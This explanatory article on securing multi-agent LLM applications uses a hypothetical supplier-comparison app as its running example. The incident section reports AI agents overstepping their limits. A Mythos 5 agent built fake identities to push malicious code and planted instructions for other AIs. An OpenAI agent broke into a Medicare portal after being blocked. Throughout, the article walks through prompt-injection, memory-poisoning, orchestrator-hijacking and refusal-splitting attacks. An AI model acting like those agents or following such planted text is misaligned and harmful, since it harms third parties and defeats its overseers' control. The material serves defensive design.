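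The independence assumption fails because pages on the same subject copy one another and a search engine returns many of the same ones every time. In the extreme case, either all 200 pages carry the planted text or none do. With *p* still at 0.001, the average exposure falls to about 0.1%, but a run that meets the text will almost certainly end in a hijack. A purchasing department that asks about valves every week could meet the text each time.

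The attempts within a run aren't independent either. A model that resists a text once will probably resist a near copy of it, which lowers the risk from repetition. But an early page may lead the agent to other pages by the same attacker, which raises *p* during the run. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how many hijacks a firm will have. It also counts every hijack equally, whether the agent can then send email or only write a misleading summary.

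### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two rules of thumb assume that some injection will succeed, so they limit what an agent can have at the same time. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) presents one of them, which concerns three conditions: the agent has access to private data, an attacker's text or images can reach the model, and the agent can communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. When all three hold, the weakness behind all prompt injection allows an attacker's text to make the agent collect the private data and send it out, as in ShadowLeak. Removing any one of the conditions prevents the theft.

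An application can easily meet the condition about outside communication by accident, because any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link is enough. A single tool can meet all three conditions, as GitHub's official MCP server did in 2025. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code repositories, and publish material from those repositories in a proposed code change.

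Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule, intended to apply until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three without starting a new context must not run autonomously. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or another reliable means of validation.

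Property C is wider than Willison's third condition, which covers only communication that could carry stolen data. Meta also includes any change of state, such as deleting a file or placing an order. If an injected instruction gets an agent to erase the firm's record of Berrick's late deliveries, no data leaves the firm, so the Rule of Two covers this case but the trifecta doesn't. Meta doesn't specify whether an agent changes state when it writes to its own memory. This matters for the Planner, which saves its plan to memory and reads it back later.

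Neither rule guarantees safety when an agent has only two of the properties. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm without any private data. An agent with no access to the firm's files could still post false complaints about Berrick on a public forum. Untrusted input and private data are also enough to corrupt the report, even without outside communication. Meta excludes misinformation in an agent's answer from the rule as a less serious consequence of injection, but it could be the most expensive one for a firm about to sign a supply contract. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to ordinary security principles and warns that designs that satisfy it can still fail.

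A harder problem arises when several agents work together. Meta states the rule for one agent in one session, and its post doesn't discuss combinations. Applied to each agent in the valve application, it gives this result:

| Agent | A: untrusted input | B: private data or systems | C: change or communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | Search results | No | Queries to the search provider |
| Reader | Web pages | No | Requests to any address |
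| Archivist | Contracts that suppliers helped to write | Contract store | No |
| Writer | Findings from the web | Contract prices | No |
| Sender | No | The analyst's email account | Email |
| Planner | Summaries of pages | Contract prices | No outside tool of its own |

Each agent satisfies the rule on its own, but the application as a whole has all three properties. The Planner can't contact anyone outside, but it can put a contract price into a brief for the Searcher, which then sends the price to the search provider. A developer should therefore apply the rule to the whole group of agents that exchange text, because otherwise splitting one dangerous agent into six would satisfy it.

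Meta's post suggests a way to lower the risk in this example. An agent may start with web access and no private data, then permanently switch off outside communication before it opens internal systems. The valve application could finish all its web research, close the connection, and only then read the contracts and write the report. At the end, it could send email only to the analyst's address, since Meta accepts sending to trusted recipients. The research would be somewhat worse because the Planner could no longer look up questions raised by the contracts. A false claim from the web would still reach the report.

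### Cost amplification

In cost amplification, which Puppala and colleagues call Denial-of-Wallet, content leads an agent into endless or needlessly expensive work. An unresolved dispute, a reference to a further document or an error that prompts a retry can be enough, even if the text contains no instructions.

The number of pages an agent reads can grow quickly. In a rough model, each page leads the agent to read *r* more pages on average. If *r* is below 1, an agent that starts with one page reads an average of 1/(1 − *r*) pages in total, which is two when *r* is 0.5 and ten when *r* is 0.9. Once *r* reaches 1, the average has no limit, and only a budget or the agent's own decision to stop reliably ends the run. An attacker can push *r* above 1 at almost no cost by running a server that generates two new pages for every page the agent opens, while the firm pays for each page the model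 reads.

Denial-of-Wallet had the highest average break rate of the 14 attack classes in *Agent-Fence*, at 62%. Under looser settings, the rate rose to 81% from a baseline of 58%. The preprint doesn't explain why this baseline differs from the 62% average. Removing the agents' ability to retry reduced the exposure significantly, but the preprint doesn't give a figure for the reduction.

The remedy is a budget that ordinary software enforces and the agent can't raise. The software can count pages, tokens, minutes and sub-agents, and end the run when any count reaches its limit. A cap on pages also caps *n* in the exposure formula. An attacker can still use up the budget on worthless pages before the agent gets to the useful ones. Separate budgets for each supplier and each website would make that harder, because a maze of pages about Corrin couldn't use up the time meant for Aldane and Berrick.

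### When no attacker is present

An agent can also exceed its task without any malicious text. This happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. AISI was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to break into, for instance to reach protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

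In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs combined. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. It also planted instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might read and run them. AISI has found no resulting harm outside the test.

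GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less dramatic. According to OpenAI, it registered accounts with outside services and used one to expose a server in the test environment to the internet. The server held attack code meant for the simulated network. The setup didn't work, but AISI counted it as unsanctioned because it involved real services outside the range and the task didn't require it.

The test itself partly explains the agent's behaviour. Some prompts contained errors that led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, and nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone. But in some runs the agent behaved this way even with the instructions it needed. AISI doesn't know how far the agent realised that the people were real. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, found the outcome unsurprising because AISI had not restricted the agents' network access. AISI's security team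 noticed the problem when general monitoring flagged data leaving over an anonymity network. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents during the run.

The other case is closer to the valve comparison because it began as ordinary research. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to find information about public medical spending in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that the task was part of an internal evaluation. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer, according to government documents summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

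A flaw in the Medicare portal's public interface let visitors run instructions on the server without an account. An OpenAI agent found the flaw, read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI said the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the site had repeatedly blocked the agent before it found a way around the blocks.

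Nobody stopped the agent during the run. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past runs, and emailed the agency on 10 September. The government made it public two weeks later.

Both cases show that an agent can cause the same kind of trouble as a hijacked one when nobody has attacked it. A filter for injected instructions would have found nothing, because the agents were pursuing the tasks they had been given. Neither case gives a failure rate for commercial research applications. Both involved models without their usual safeguards, and AISI reports no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. AISI concludes that containment shouldn't depend on the model obeying its limits, and is adding detailed network controls and live monitoring to its cyber tests.

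The developer of the valve application can apply the same principle to the Reader. Software outside the model can restrict the Reader's fetch tool to addresses that the search engine returned, allow it to request pages but not submit data, and stop its attempts to reach a site that refuses access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that even a valid login doesn't determine what an agent is allowed to do in a system. These restrictions would keep the Reader from some useful pages, including those it could find only by following links. They also apply only to the Reader's own requests, not to the summary it passes back to the Planner.

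## Delegation: how one misled agent misleads the next

The Reader in the valve application can't send email, but its summary goes to the Planner, and the Planner tells the Sender what to send. A stranger who plants text on a web page may therefore get an email sent from the analyst's account without communicating with the Sender. Security researchers call a program in the Sender's position a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

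Hardy illustrated the term in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also stored usage statistics in a company directory, so it had permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging notes. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the notes overwrote the billing records.

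The compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. Hardy considered having it check for forbidden file names, but some people had good reason to write in that directory, and the list of sensitive files would keep growing. His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The company gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies one for the debugging file. A customer who has no capability for the billing file can't pass one to the compiler.

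In the valve application, suppose a post in the forum thread claims that a "verification desk" must confirm any price comparison that cites the thread. The desk's address belongs to Corrin. The Reader includes this requirement in its summary, along with the leaking seals. The Planner takes it for a step good research requires and tells the Sender to copy the report to the desk. Following that instruction, the Sender sends Berrick's price of 41 euros to a competitor from the analyst's own account.

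Hardy's customer changed only the data flow, since the compiler ran its usual steps with the wrong file name. Planted text can also change an agent's control flow by adding a step.

### Four ways text can spread

Researchers use several terms for attacks that pass from one agent to another:

| Term | What happens | In the valve application |
|---|---|---|
| Control-flow hijacking | Outside text changes which agents or tools the application calls | A false error message on a page leads the Planner to call the Sender |
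| Boundary laundering | One agent's untrusted data reaches the next agent as a trusted instruction | The Planner pastes a sentence from the forum into the Sender's brief |
| Self-copying prompt | Planted text makes each agent repeat it | The text appears in the Reader's summary, then in the report, then in whatever reads the report |
| Poisoned shared memory | Planted text enters a store that other agents or later sessions read | The Planner saves the forum's "requirement" in its plan and reads it back after the page has left its context |

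One attack can fit several of these descriptions. Hijacking is an outcome, and laundering is the step at which text gains authority it didn't have. Laundered text does no harm if the Sender ignores it, and a page can hijack an orchestrator without laundering if the orchestrator reads the page itself.

### Hijacking an orchestrator with a false error

An orchestrator decides which agent to call next partly from the error messages and progress reports that its sub-agents return. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes attacks that exploit this reliance. In the simplest example, a user asks to see a file. The file-reading agent opens it and finds a fake permission error stating that the file must be run as a program before it can be read. The agent returns this text as its result. The orchestrator mistakes it for a real error and tells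 a code-running agent to run the file, which contains the attacker's program.

The team tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, close to their default settings, with four models of the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 generation. A malicious web page got the systems to run a program that gave the attacker control of the computer in 45% to 64% of runs, depending on the orchestrator. Injection texts from earlier research succeeded at most 1% of the time. GPT-4o never ran such a program when a user directly asked it to, but systems built on GPT-4o did so in 58% to 90% of the web-page attacks.

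The averages are approximate, since the rates given for individual models are higher for four of the five orchestrators, at up to 77%. The team also presents hijacking as a different attack from indirect prompt injection because the earlier texts failed, which is a weak reason given that they tried only three templates. The planted page still contains an instruction that an agent follows, though that agent may not be the one that read the page.

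All four models are now old, so the rates provide little evidence about current models. The weakness is hard to eliminate, because an orchestrator has to act on error messages to recover from real errors.

### OMNI-LEAK and access control

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested access control, in which software checks a user's rights before an agent can fetch a record, as a protection for an orchestrator with two sub-agents. One sub-agent queried a database and the other sent email. The database had a public table and a private table of employees' social security numbers. The database agent could open the private table only for a user with the necessary privileges.

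The attacker has no such privileges but can get text into the public table, for instance through a customer complaint that software files automatically. Later, a privileged employee asks which department a colleague works in, and the database agent reads the planted text along with the answer. The agent follows the planted text, fetches the social security numbers, and returns them to the orchestrator with a request to forward them. The orchestrator passes the request to the email agent, which sends the numbers to the attacker. The access control works as designed but doesn't prevent the leak, because the employee is allowed to see the numbers.

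Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in one version that used knowledge of the database's structure and one that didn't. They combined these with five ordinary questions and three database sizes, and ran each combination ten times, which made 3,000 runs per model. Dividing the number of runs by the number of leaks gives the expected number of queries per leak. The ranges cover the three database sizes:

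| Model | Attacker knows the structure | Attacker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no leaks | No leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | No leaks |

These figures average over effective and ineffective attacks. The most effective category of attack on GPT-4.1 needed only 10 to 17 queries when the attacker didn't know the structure. Even a rate of one leak in 500 queries matters in daily use. If 100 employees each ask one question a day, the chance of at least one leak within five days is 63%.

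Claude Sonnet 4 often identified the planted text as suspicious. But when the researchers used it as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini for the sub-agents, one in every 6 to 16 queries caused a leak. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted instruction, and the paraphrase no longer looked like an attack. When the researchers swapped the two models, at most one query in 84 caused a leak, and four of the six test conditions produced none. Running the Reader on a small model and the Planner on a strong one saves money, but it is the more dangerous arrangement.

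Another variant had no email agent, and the attacker wanted the private data copied into the public table. Claude Sonnet 4 never copied the data as a lone database agent when the attacker didn't know the structure. With an orchestrator above it, it copied the data once in 78 to 500 queries. Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly safer with an orchestrator, so testing a single agent doesn't show whether a group will be more or less safe.

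The largest database had only 100 rows per table, and the attacks were fixed texts, most of them quite blunt.

### Fourteen attack vectors

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared a wider range of ways to attack one application. Their system processes financial filings with six agents: an orchestrator and five others that retrieve documents, run code, analyse, check compliance and write the output. The researchers defined 14 attack vectors and tried 50 texts for each. An attempt succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted role, despite standing instructions to reject unauthorized requests.

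| Route | Vectors | Instructions only | With four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |

The first defence attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of origin to every message. The other three are a filter on text entering or leaving each agent, a role-based limit on each agent's tools, and a monitor for unusual message patterns. Paul and Nandy report that the four together cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The right-hand column averages about 3.2% when weighted by the number of vectors, and they don't explain why this differs from the 4.2% they report.

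For each vector, the table gives the highest rate among the three models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B), so it doesn't describe any single system. All three models date from 2024, and the attack texts were a fixed set.

Signing and origin records alone reduced attacks through messages from 31% to 2.8%, which is also hard to explain. A signature proves that the Reader wrote the summary and that nobody altered it on the way, but a misled Reader would also sign a summary containing a stranger's instructions. Signatures can stop forged messages, but stopping instructions passed on in a signed summary would depend on the record of origin and on the next agent acting on it.

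### Text that copies itself, and text that stays in memory

In OMNI-LEAK, the planted instruction had to pass through only three agents. A self-copying prompt can go further because it tells each agent to repeat it in its output. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits two earlier projects, Morris II and Prompt Infection, with showing that such prompts can spread through AI applications and directly between agents. Morris II ran in a simulated company's email system, and its success depended on how the assistants retrieved old messages. According to a summary by Triedman and colleagues, Prompt Infection led multi-agent systems built on GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time.

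Summaries offer some protection against self-copying, because a self-copying prompt works only if its wording survives, and the Reader will probably drop most of that wording when it reduces a long page to two lines. They offer much less protection against laundering, because a laundered request works as long as its meaning survives, as it did when GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the request in OMNI-LEAK.

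Shared memory spreads text without any copying instruction. AutoGen's group chat, for example, gives every agent the same message history, so one poisoned message reaches them all, as *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out. Memory can also carry text from one session to the next. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes this with two operations. After session *t*, the software updates the memory:

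*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ)

Here *τ*ₜ is the record of the session, including any pages the agent read. When the next task *x*ₜ₊₁ arrives, the software retrieves what seems relevant:

*c*ₜ₊₁ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁)

A planted sentence in *τ*ₜ can therefore reach a later session in which no agent opens the page, so a filter on fetched pages has nothing to inspect. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that existing injection defences don't cover memory poisoning, and that agents that write and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit.

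The planted text must be saved to memory, be retrieved later, and then affect what an agent does. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, measured the last step by storing a malicious rule about tool use, clearing the conversation and assigning ordinary tasks. GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the attacker's tool more than 90% of the time, and a rule about the order of steps worked in 53% to 69% of cases. Harmless memories never had either effect. The attacker in these tests could interact with the agent, which is a stronger position than controlling a web page. The tests also used memory that belonged to one agent.

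*AgentCanary* (2026) tested poisoned memory on 12 models and found attack success rates from 3.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 67.3% for GLM-4.7-Flash. The rate exceeded 35% for ten of the models, apparently because many agents treat anything retrieved from memory as trustworthy.

Keeping only the records of successful work doesn't remove the danger, because a correct final result doesn't verify every statement in the record. In *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), a team of agents receives records of past tasks that ended in a verified success. A malicious member then cites a false claim planted in one of those records to support a wrong answer.

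### Why secure agents can form an insecure application

Peters-Gill and colleagues show that giving each agent a better defence isn't enough. They used CaMeL, a defence in which a model writes a program of tool calls before it sees any untrusted data, so that the data can't add a call. This gives the agent control-flow integrity, meaning that its tool calls stay within a plan fixed by its user's instruction and other trusted information.

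Their counterexample has three agents, all protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. The user asks the orchestrator to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. A database agent fetches the records, and a notification agent can send both Slack messages and email. One record contains an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

The planted instruction changes neither the database agent's plan nor the orchestrator's. But the orchestrator's program appends the summary to its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treats the whole message as its user's instruction and writes a plan with two calls, one to Slack and one to the outside address. It has followed the rule that only its user may determine the plan, but its user's message now includes text written by a stranger.

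Peters-Gill and colleagues then generalise the example. They consider applications in which the agents form a tree: the user speaks only to the agent at the top, and every other agent has one parent, which calls it as a tool and acts as its user. They assume that the agents are flexible enough to meet two conditions:

1. For any agent and any of its tools, some instruction makes the agent call that tool and return the result to its user.
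2. For any agent, any two of its tools and any arguments to the first, some instruction makes the agent call the first tool with those arguments and then the second with arguments that depend on the first one's result. The two tools may be the same, and a sub-agent counts as a tool.

They call this the expressivity assumption. They claim that if an application has more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, the application as a whole lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it individually.

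The proof starts with an agent that has an untrusted tool, such as the Reader with its web pages. Since the application is a tree with more than one agent, this agent must have a child or a parent.

- **It has a child.** By condition 2, some instruction makes the agent call the untrusted tool and then call the child with an instruction that depends on the result. The child's plan now depends on untrusted data.
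- **It has a parent.** By condition 1, there is an instruction, *q*, that makes the agent call the untrusted tool and return the result to its parent. By condition 2, some instruction makes the parent call the agent with *q*, then call the same agent again with an instruction that depends on the first answer. The agent's second plan now depends on untrusted data.

The parent calls the same agent twice because it may have no other children. The Planner's second search, on Berrick's seals, followed a similar pattern with two different agents.

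### A Planner that can send only fixed templates

The expressivity assumption describes a general-purpose assistant well, but a developer can build something less flexible. Suppose the Planner can give the Sender only one instruction, "Email the attached report to the analyst." For the Reader, it can only choose one of three suppliers and one of four topics on a form, and ordinary software supplies the page addresses. The Planner then has 12 possible briefs for the Reader and one for the Sender. The proof no longer applies, because the Planner can't put text from a web page into any of them.

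A page can still influence which of the 12 briefs the Planner chooses. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a loss of control-flow integrity, because the trusted plan already contained every branch. The proof therefore needs a strict reading of "depend on", in which the next instruction depends on an untrusted result only if that result can add something to it that trusted instructions hadn't provided for.

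The restriction limits what the system can research. "Seals" isn't one of the four topics, so the Planner could never have ordered the second search. If the developer adds a free-text field for new topics, an attacker can put an instruction in it. The Writer can't work from templates, because its job is to turn findings from the web into a report. But it has no tools, so planted text can distort the report but can't make the Writer send an email.

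The proof also establishes only that an attack path exists, not how often users give the instructions that open it or how often planted text then succeeds. The team's own benchmark used non-adaptive attacks. On average across five models, 0.2% of them succeeded when CaMeL protected each agent separately, compared with 12.9% when it protected none. All the remaining successes involved boundary laundering, and a version of CaMeL that keeps untrusted values out of the briefs stopped them.

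Protecting each agent individually still helps. With CaMeL on each agent, OMNI-LEAK failed in all five trials. Five failures are statistically compatible with an attack success rate of up to 45%, so the way CaMeL blocks the attack is stronger evidence than the trial results. OMNI-LEAK requires the database agent to add a query for the private table, and CaMeL doesn't let untrusted data add one.

### How dividing a task weakens refusals

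Models are trained to refuse harmful requests, but this protection can also fail in a group of agents. Here the attacker is the user, as in a jailbreak. If an orchestrator divides a harmful request, each sub-agent may receive a step that looks harmless on its own.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents Bring Deeper Harm*, gave harmful requests both to open-weight models directly and to research agents built on the same models. For one model, the share of requests not refused rose from 7% to 49% when it ran as an agent. Dividing the work into steps and assigning professional roles, such as planner or writer, both made refusals less likely.

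The size of the effect depends on how one counts refusals. Chen and colleagues counted a response as a failure to refuse if it lacked certain standard refusal phrases, but a long report can lack those phrases without containing anything harmful. By that measure, one of the larger models failed to refuse 77% of requests when it worked as a research agent. When another language model judged the responses, the figure was 10%. The tests don't show how often commercial research products, which may have their own filters, would refuse.

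A refusal by one agent doesn't necessarily stop the others. In one of Triedman and colleagues' AutoGen runs, the coding agent refused to write a malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote one with a warning not to run it, and the code-running agent ran it.

A developer can reduce this risk by checking the user's whole request before the orchestrator divides it, and the finished report before anyone receives it. The second check should be separate from the agent that writes the report. Chen and colleagues' analysis of one model's internal states suggests that the writing agent could recognise the assembled material as harmful and still not refuse.

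## Permission scoping for agents, sub-agents and credentials

Permission scoping means deciding in advance what an agent can access, so that a misled agent has little to misuse. It applies the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, a program or user should have only the access its task needs. If the Reader has no email tool, it can't carry out a planted instruction to send an email, whether or not its training would make it refuse.

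### Limits outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu et al., 2026) argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Separate software, called a reference monitor, checks each action against a written policy before the agent takes it. The policy comes from the user, an administrator or the developer, and nothing the agent reads can extend it.

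The team analysed eleven real attacks on agent products and found a breach of least privilege in six and an uncontrolled flow of information in all eleven. Tighter permissions would have helped in many of these cases, but developers also have to control where data goes after an agent has read it with permission.

The best argument against strict permissions is that nobody knows in advance what an agent will need. A phone app's developer knows what the app does and can list its permissions before anyone installs it. An agent gets its task in a sentence or two, and some of its needs become clear only partway through. Before the analyst's run, nobody could have predicted a search for tests of Berrick's seals. Christodorescu and colleagues accept this and treat it as an open research problem. A model could write the policy for each task, but then the policy would be only as reliable as the model.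 The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) adds that granting each permission only when a task needs it, and revoking it straight afterwards, is awkward for recurring jobs such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

This argument is weaker for the valve application than for a general assistant. The developer can't predict which pages the Reader will need, but does know that the Searcher never needs the contract store and that the Sender writes to one person. The unpredictable access is mostly to public material, and the permissions that could do the most damage are easy to set in advance.

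### Four kinds of scope

A permission can limit an agent's tools, the arguments those tools accept, the data its credentials open, or the network destinations it can reach. The Sender needs all four limits:

| Scope | Limit for the Sender | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | `send_email` only | Planted text gets the Sender to delete messages |
| Arguments | The recipient must be the analyst | The report goes to Corrin |
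| Data | Its credentials can send mail but not read the mailbox | The Sender quotes old correspondence with Berrick |
| Destinations | The firm's mail server only | A compromised email tool uploads the report to another server |

Different software enforces each limit. The application decides which tools to offer and checks the arguments, the mail server checks the credentials, and a firewall or proxy checks the destination. A mistake in one place therefore doesn't remove the other limits.

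Hiding a tool from the model is weaker than blocking calls to it. If the application leaves `delete_email` out of the list it shows the Sender, the model may still write a call with that name, perhaps because a web page mentioned it, so the software has to refuse to run the call.

### Whose authority an agent uses

An agent can use its user's authority or have its own account. An early revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) describes both. A user can sign in through a browser, which gives the application a token that identifies her, or the application can identify itself without impersonating anyone.

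Suppose the Archivist has its own account, which can open every contract. An employee who isn't allowed to see the contracts can then ask the application for the prices in them, and the Archivist becomes a confused deputy. If the Archivist uses the employee's authority instead, the contract store rejects the request, just as it would if the employee made it directly.

But the analyst's authority covers far more than one comparison. She may be able to open hundreds of other contracts, and planted text could misuse that right, as in OMNI-LEAK. A safer rule permits an action only if it belongs to three sets at once:

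*U* ∩ *R* ∩ *T*

Here *U* is what the user may do, *R* is what the agent's role allows, and *T* is what the current task needs. Ordinary login systems handle *U* well, but their designers assumed predictable software and a single identity, either a person or a fixed machine account, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Their logs may record that the analyst sent an email but not that an agent wrote it.

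Applications usually show what they are allowed to do with access tokens, which are strings that a server accepts as proof of permission. OAuth, the common standard for issuing access tokens, lets the analyst authorize an application without giving it her password. A token can have a scope, such as reading contracts, and an expiry time. It can also have an audience, meaning the one server that should accept it.

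Token exchange can narrow this authority at each hand-over. When the Planner calls the Archivist, the application sends its existing token to the authorization server, which issues tokens, and requests a new one that can only read from the contract store and expires after five minutes. Under the OAuth standard for token exchange, the new token can name both the analyst and the agent acting for her, which solves the problem with the log. The standard doesn't guarantee that the new token is narrower, so the firm has to configure the authorization server to enforce this.

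The current MCP specification, dated 28 July 2026, contains some of these protections. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the application to name the server it wants a token for, and requires each server to reject tokens meant for another. If someone stole the Archivist's token for the contract store, the mail server would reject it. A server that calls another service needs a separate token for that service and must not forward the one it received. The specification also recommends short token lifetimes but doesn't say how short.

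The protections have gaps. Authorization is optional in MCP, and servers that run as local programs take their credentials from the environment, in practice often from settings on the same machine. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, reports that many developers still omit the named server and the audience check, although both are compulsory when authorization is implemented. A long task can also accumulate permissions, because the Agentic AI Foundation says an application that needs an extra scope partway through should keep the scopes it asked for earlier. Its token may therefore be most powerful late in the run, after the agents have read the most untrusted text.

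Short token lifetimes and audience restrictions mainly protect against theft and do little against a hijacked agent. If the Archivist is misled by planted text, it still has a valid token for the right server and can misuse it within seconds. To limit misuse, the firm has to narrow what the token permits.

### What sub-agents get from their parents

Some frameworks let an agent create sub-agents while it works, and these may receive much more access than their tasks need. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examined three open-source frameworks: OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero.

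By default, sub-agents in OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, get every tool available to them except four that manage sessions. The rest include web browsing, file operations, installed plugins and a shell, which runs commands on the computer. A sub-agent also receives its parent's login profiles as a fallback.

In one demonstration, the researchers created a sub-agent for a purpose unrelated to running commands. They then told it to take a program disguised as a music file, make it executable, run it and set it to start at every login. The sub-agent did all of this, and the framework never intervened. The researchers had changed the default settings to allow command-line access, and nothing limited that access to the sub-agents that needed it.

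Sub-agents can inherit instructions along with access. In one experiment, researchers told a parent agent to read a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn", then had it create a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. When the sub-agent received a message containing the word, it read the file too. A poisoned instruction could spread the same way, and removing it from the parent wouldn't remove it from sub-agents already running.

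Cai and colleagues reproduced the OpenClaw weaknesses with models from five other vendors, which suggests that the weaknesses come from the framework. Hermes and Agent Zero give each sub-agent a narrower starting prompt, and Hermes asks the user to confirm some critical commands. Neither restricts an agent's tools by role, though this was harder to exploit than in OpenClaw. The team reports no success rates, so the demonstrations show that these attacks are possible but not how often they would work.

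Their remedy is a capability registry. When a parent creates a sub-agent, the registry records the tools that the new agent's role requires, and separate software checks every call against this record. For a sub-agent *b* with role *ρ*(*b*), the aim is:

Access(*b*) ⊆ *τ*(*ρ*(*b*))

The function *τ* maps a role to its resources. Nobody can change the record after the sub-agent starts, and a parent can't grant a permission it lacks. Cai and colleagues explain how the registry would have blocked their attacks, but they don't report testing a working version.

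The restriction on parents stops an agent from gaining power by creating a stronger sub-agent. In the valve application, however, the Planner would need access to the contracts and to email to create the Archivist and the Sender. That would be a problem because the Planner reads summaries of strangers' web pages. The developer can avoid this by having ordinary software start the five sub-agents with fixed permissions. The Planner can then call the Sender without holding an email credential.

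### Permissions that change during a task

A fixed record of permissions doesn't help with needs that emerge halfway through. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, propose a system that writes a policy for each task and updates it as the agent works. A policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. In Progent's notation, slightly shortened, a rule for the Sender could be:

```
allow send_email
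when { to == "analyst" and attachment == "supplier-report" }
```

Progent checks each tool call against its rules in a fixed order, without using a model. It applies the rules that forbid calls first, then the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule. It then returns an error message so the agent can try another way to finish the task.

A model does write the rules. It drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything untrusted. It may later propose changes based on what the tools return. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that a policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only when:

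*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An SMT solver, a program that can settle logical questions of this kind, tests whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one didn't. If it would, the new policy needs approval. A forum thread might fool the rule-writing model into adding Corrin's address to the Sender's rule, but the solver would classify the change as an expansion. The analyst could then decide whether to approve it, or a standing rule could deny all expansions.

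Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule-writer:

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| A careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Progent preserved the agent's utility, and only 6% of updates needed approval. On ASB, another agent benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. A single policy around a group of seven agents also stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had previously succeeded.

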